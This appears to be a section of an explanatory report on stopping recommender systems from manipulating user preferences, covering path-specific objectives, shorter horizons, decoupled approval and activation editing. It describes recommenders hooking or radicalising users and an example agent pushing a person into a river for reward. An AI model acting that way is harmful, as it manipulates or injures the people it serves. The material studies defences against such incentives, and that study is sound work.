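Designers can also change what they reward without changing what the system knows. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines delicate state as any part of the world, such as a user's preferences, that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. The proposed method gives an action no credit for rewards it earns by changing delicate state, which removes the instrumental control incentive on that state.

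For each action $a$, the designers choose a default action $\bar a$ and work out how the preferences $Z$ would have developed after the default. They then score $a$ as if the preferences had developed that way:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\,\big]$$

Here $U$ is the total reward and $\pi$ is the policy the system expects to follow afterwards. Suppose the default for the two-state user is to show A, which leaves a neutral user neutral. The calculation treats the user as still neutral after B is shown, so showing B earns 0.2 now and 0.5 at each later step, for a total of 0.2 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.7. Showing A earns 5.0. The recommender therefore shows A to neutral users, but it still shows B to users who are already hooked, because it can respond to preferences that it has no incentive to create.

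A myopic recommender would make the same choices here as one with the path-specific objective. The two differ when an action has a delayed benefit that doesn't depend on changing preferences. For example, a reliable news summary might get fewer clicks today but make people more likely to return tomorrow. The path-specific objective can credit the summary for those later visits, which a discount factor of 0 excludes.

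Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent sent to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. With a path-specific objective that treats the person as still on the path, pushing gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

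**What designers need to know about users.** The objective requires a causal diagram that separates preferences from everything else, some way to estimate present preferences, and a prediction of how people with the default preferences would respond to each recommendation. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to choose those preferences:

| Baseline | Preferences used in the score | What designers must know |
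|---|---|---|
| Policy | Those that would develop under a trusted policy | How recommendations change users |
| State | Those that would develop under a chosen rule | How preferences normally change |
| Fixed | Those the user has now | The user's present preferences |

Experiments on users generally cannot supply all of this. For effects beyond one step, the objective combines the preferences a user would develop under one recommendation with the other circumstances that would develop under another, and no real user experiences that combination. Farquhar and colleagues note that designers can calculate the effect in a simulator or estimate it by making further assumptions. The remedy therefore uses a model of humans in training, as the preference-shift penalty did, though the finished policy need not include it.

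They tested all three baselines in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. They treated users' preferences as delicate, but not loyalty, since they considered it fair to win loyalty through good service. All three baselines slowed the change in preferences with little loss of accuracy. Context swapping slowed the change at first but eventually increased it.

Preferences changed under every version, because in this simulation even random recommendations change them. Farquhar and colleagues call such an environment unstable, meaning that actions can do harm even when nothing rewards the harm. If the most interesting article for a reader also radicalises them, removing the incentive to radicalise won't protect them.

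A limit on influence could cover such side effects. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing a user's preferences with those they would have had under a baseline policy, then capping both the shift at each step and the total shift. This comparison requires much the same knowledge of users, and someone has to decide how much change is acceptable. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compared eight possible objectives for systems that can influence preferences. Each either risked permitting undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

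### Comparing the remedies

| Where designers act | Policy only stores values | Policy encodes user state or dynamics | Policy consults the dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and feedback | Prevents learned influence if rewards don't depend on responses the system can change | Also gives training less information from which to build a user model | Helps less if the model already knows about people from earlier training |
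| Horizon | Removes credit for later clicks | Weakens the reason to learn dynamics, but present state stays useful | Weakens the reason to use the dynamics, but may leave the knowledge in place |
| Objective | Removes the incentive without any need to inspect the network | Does the same, but the policy may still encode users | Does the same, but a new goal could bring the incentive back |
| Activations | May find nothing about dynamics to edit | Allows detection and editing, but training may restore what was removed | Allows designers to edit predicted effects, with the same risk |

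Designers can change the feedback while still getting it from people. Farquhar and colleagues describe an earlier proposal, decoupled approval, in which the system receives feedback on a different action from the one it took. For a recommender, this could mean asking people to judge a recommendation other than the one they had just received. The recommender would then gain less by influencing their judgement.

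Shortening the horizon is the easiest change to make, but choosing a safe horizon requires knowledge of users. In the two-state example, hooking users yields a higher return only when the discount factor is above 0.6, so 0.5 would be low enough. If a single showing of B always hooked a neutral user, the threshold would fall to 0.43, and 0.5 would no longer be safe. Even a discount factor of 0 doesn't protect users if engineers select among versions by how many people are still active months later. A shorter horizon also gives up the delayed benefits that a path-specific objective can keep.

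For a recommender in use, changing the objective or the feedback seems a better first step than editing activations. Either change can work whether the policy stores values or plans, and designers rarely know which it does. Activations are more useful for checking whether training has produced knowledge the designers did not expect.

### Whether the inside matters at all

If a recommender hooks people, the harm is the same whether it used a lookup table or planned ahead. This supports the view that safety research should concentrate on behaviour and incentives. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, show that these diagrams can also reveal which variables a system could have an incentive to observe, without access to the network. Farquhar and colleagues go further and treat influence as intentional if the system has an incentive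 for it, regardless of how the system works inside.

That view is persuasive for a recommender with a fixed reward. A regulator would learn more about whether it was changing people by comparing randomly assigned groups of users, as in the test suggested for YouTube, than by probing the network. If the groups differed, the regulator could require a new objective without first determining whether the network had a model of its users.

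Incentive analysis is less informative about goals that nobody has given the system yet. A chatbot rewarded for one reply at a time has no incentive to shape what its users want next month, but it may have learned how to. If a customer then instructs it to build a loyal following, the original incentive diagram no longer applies, and the chatbot's behaviour will depend partly on what it has already learned about people. Behavioural tests can reveal some of that knowledge, but only for goals the testers think to try.

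What an inspector should conclude from a user model also depends on the system's task. Representing users' tastes helps a recommender do its job, so finding such a representation is little evidence of manipulation. In a system built to design proteins, a detailed representation of its operators would be a reason to stop and investigate. Excluding models of humans has its clearest advantage in systems like this, because overseers would only have to detect that the system was modelling people, not judge why.
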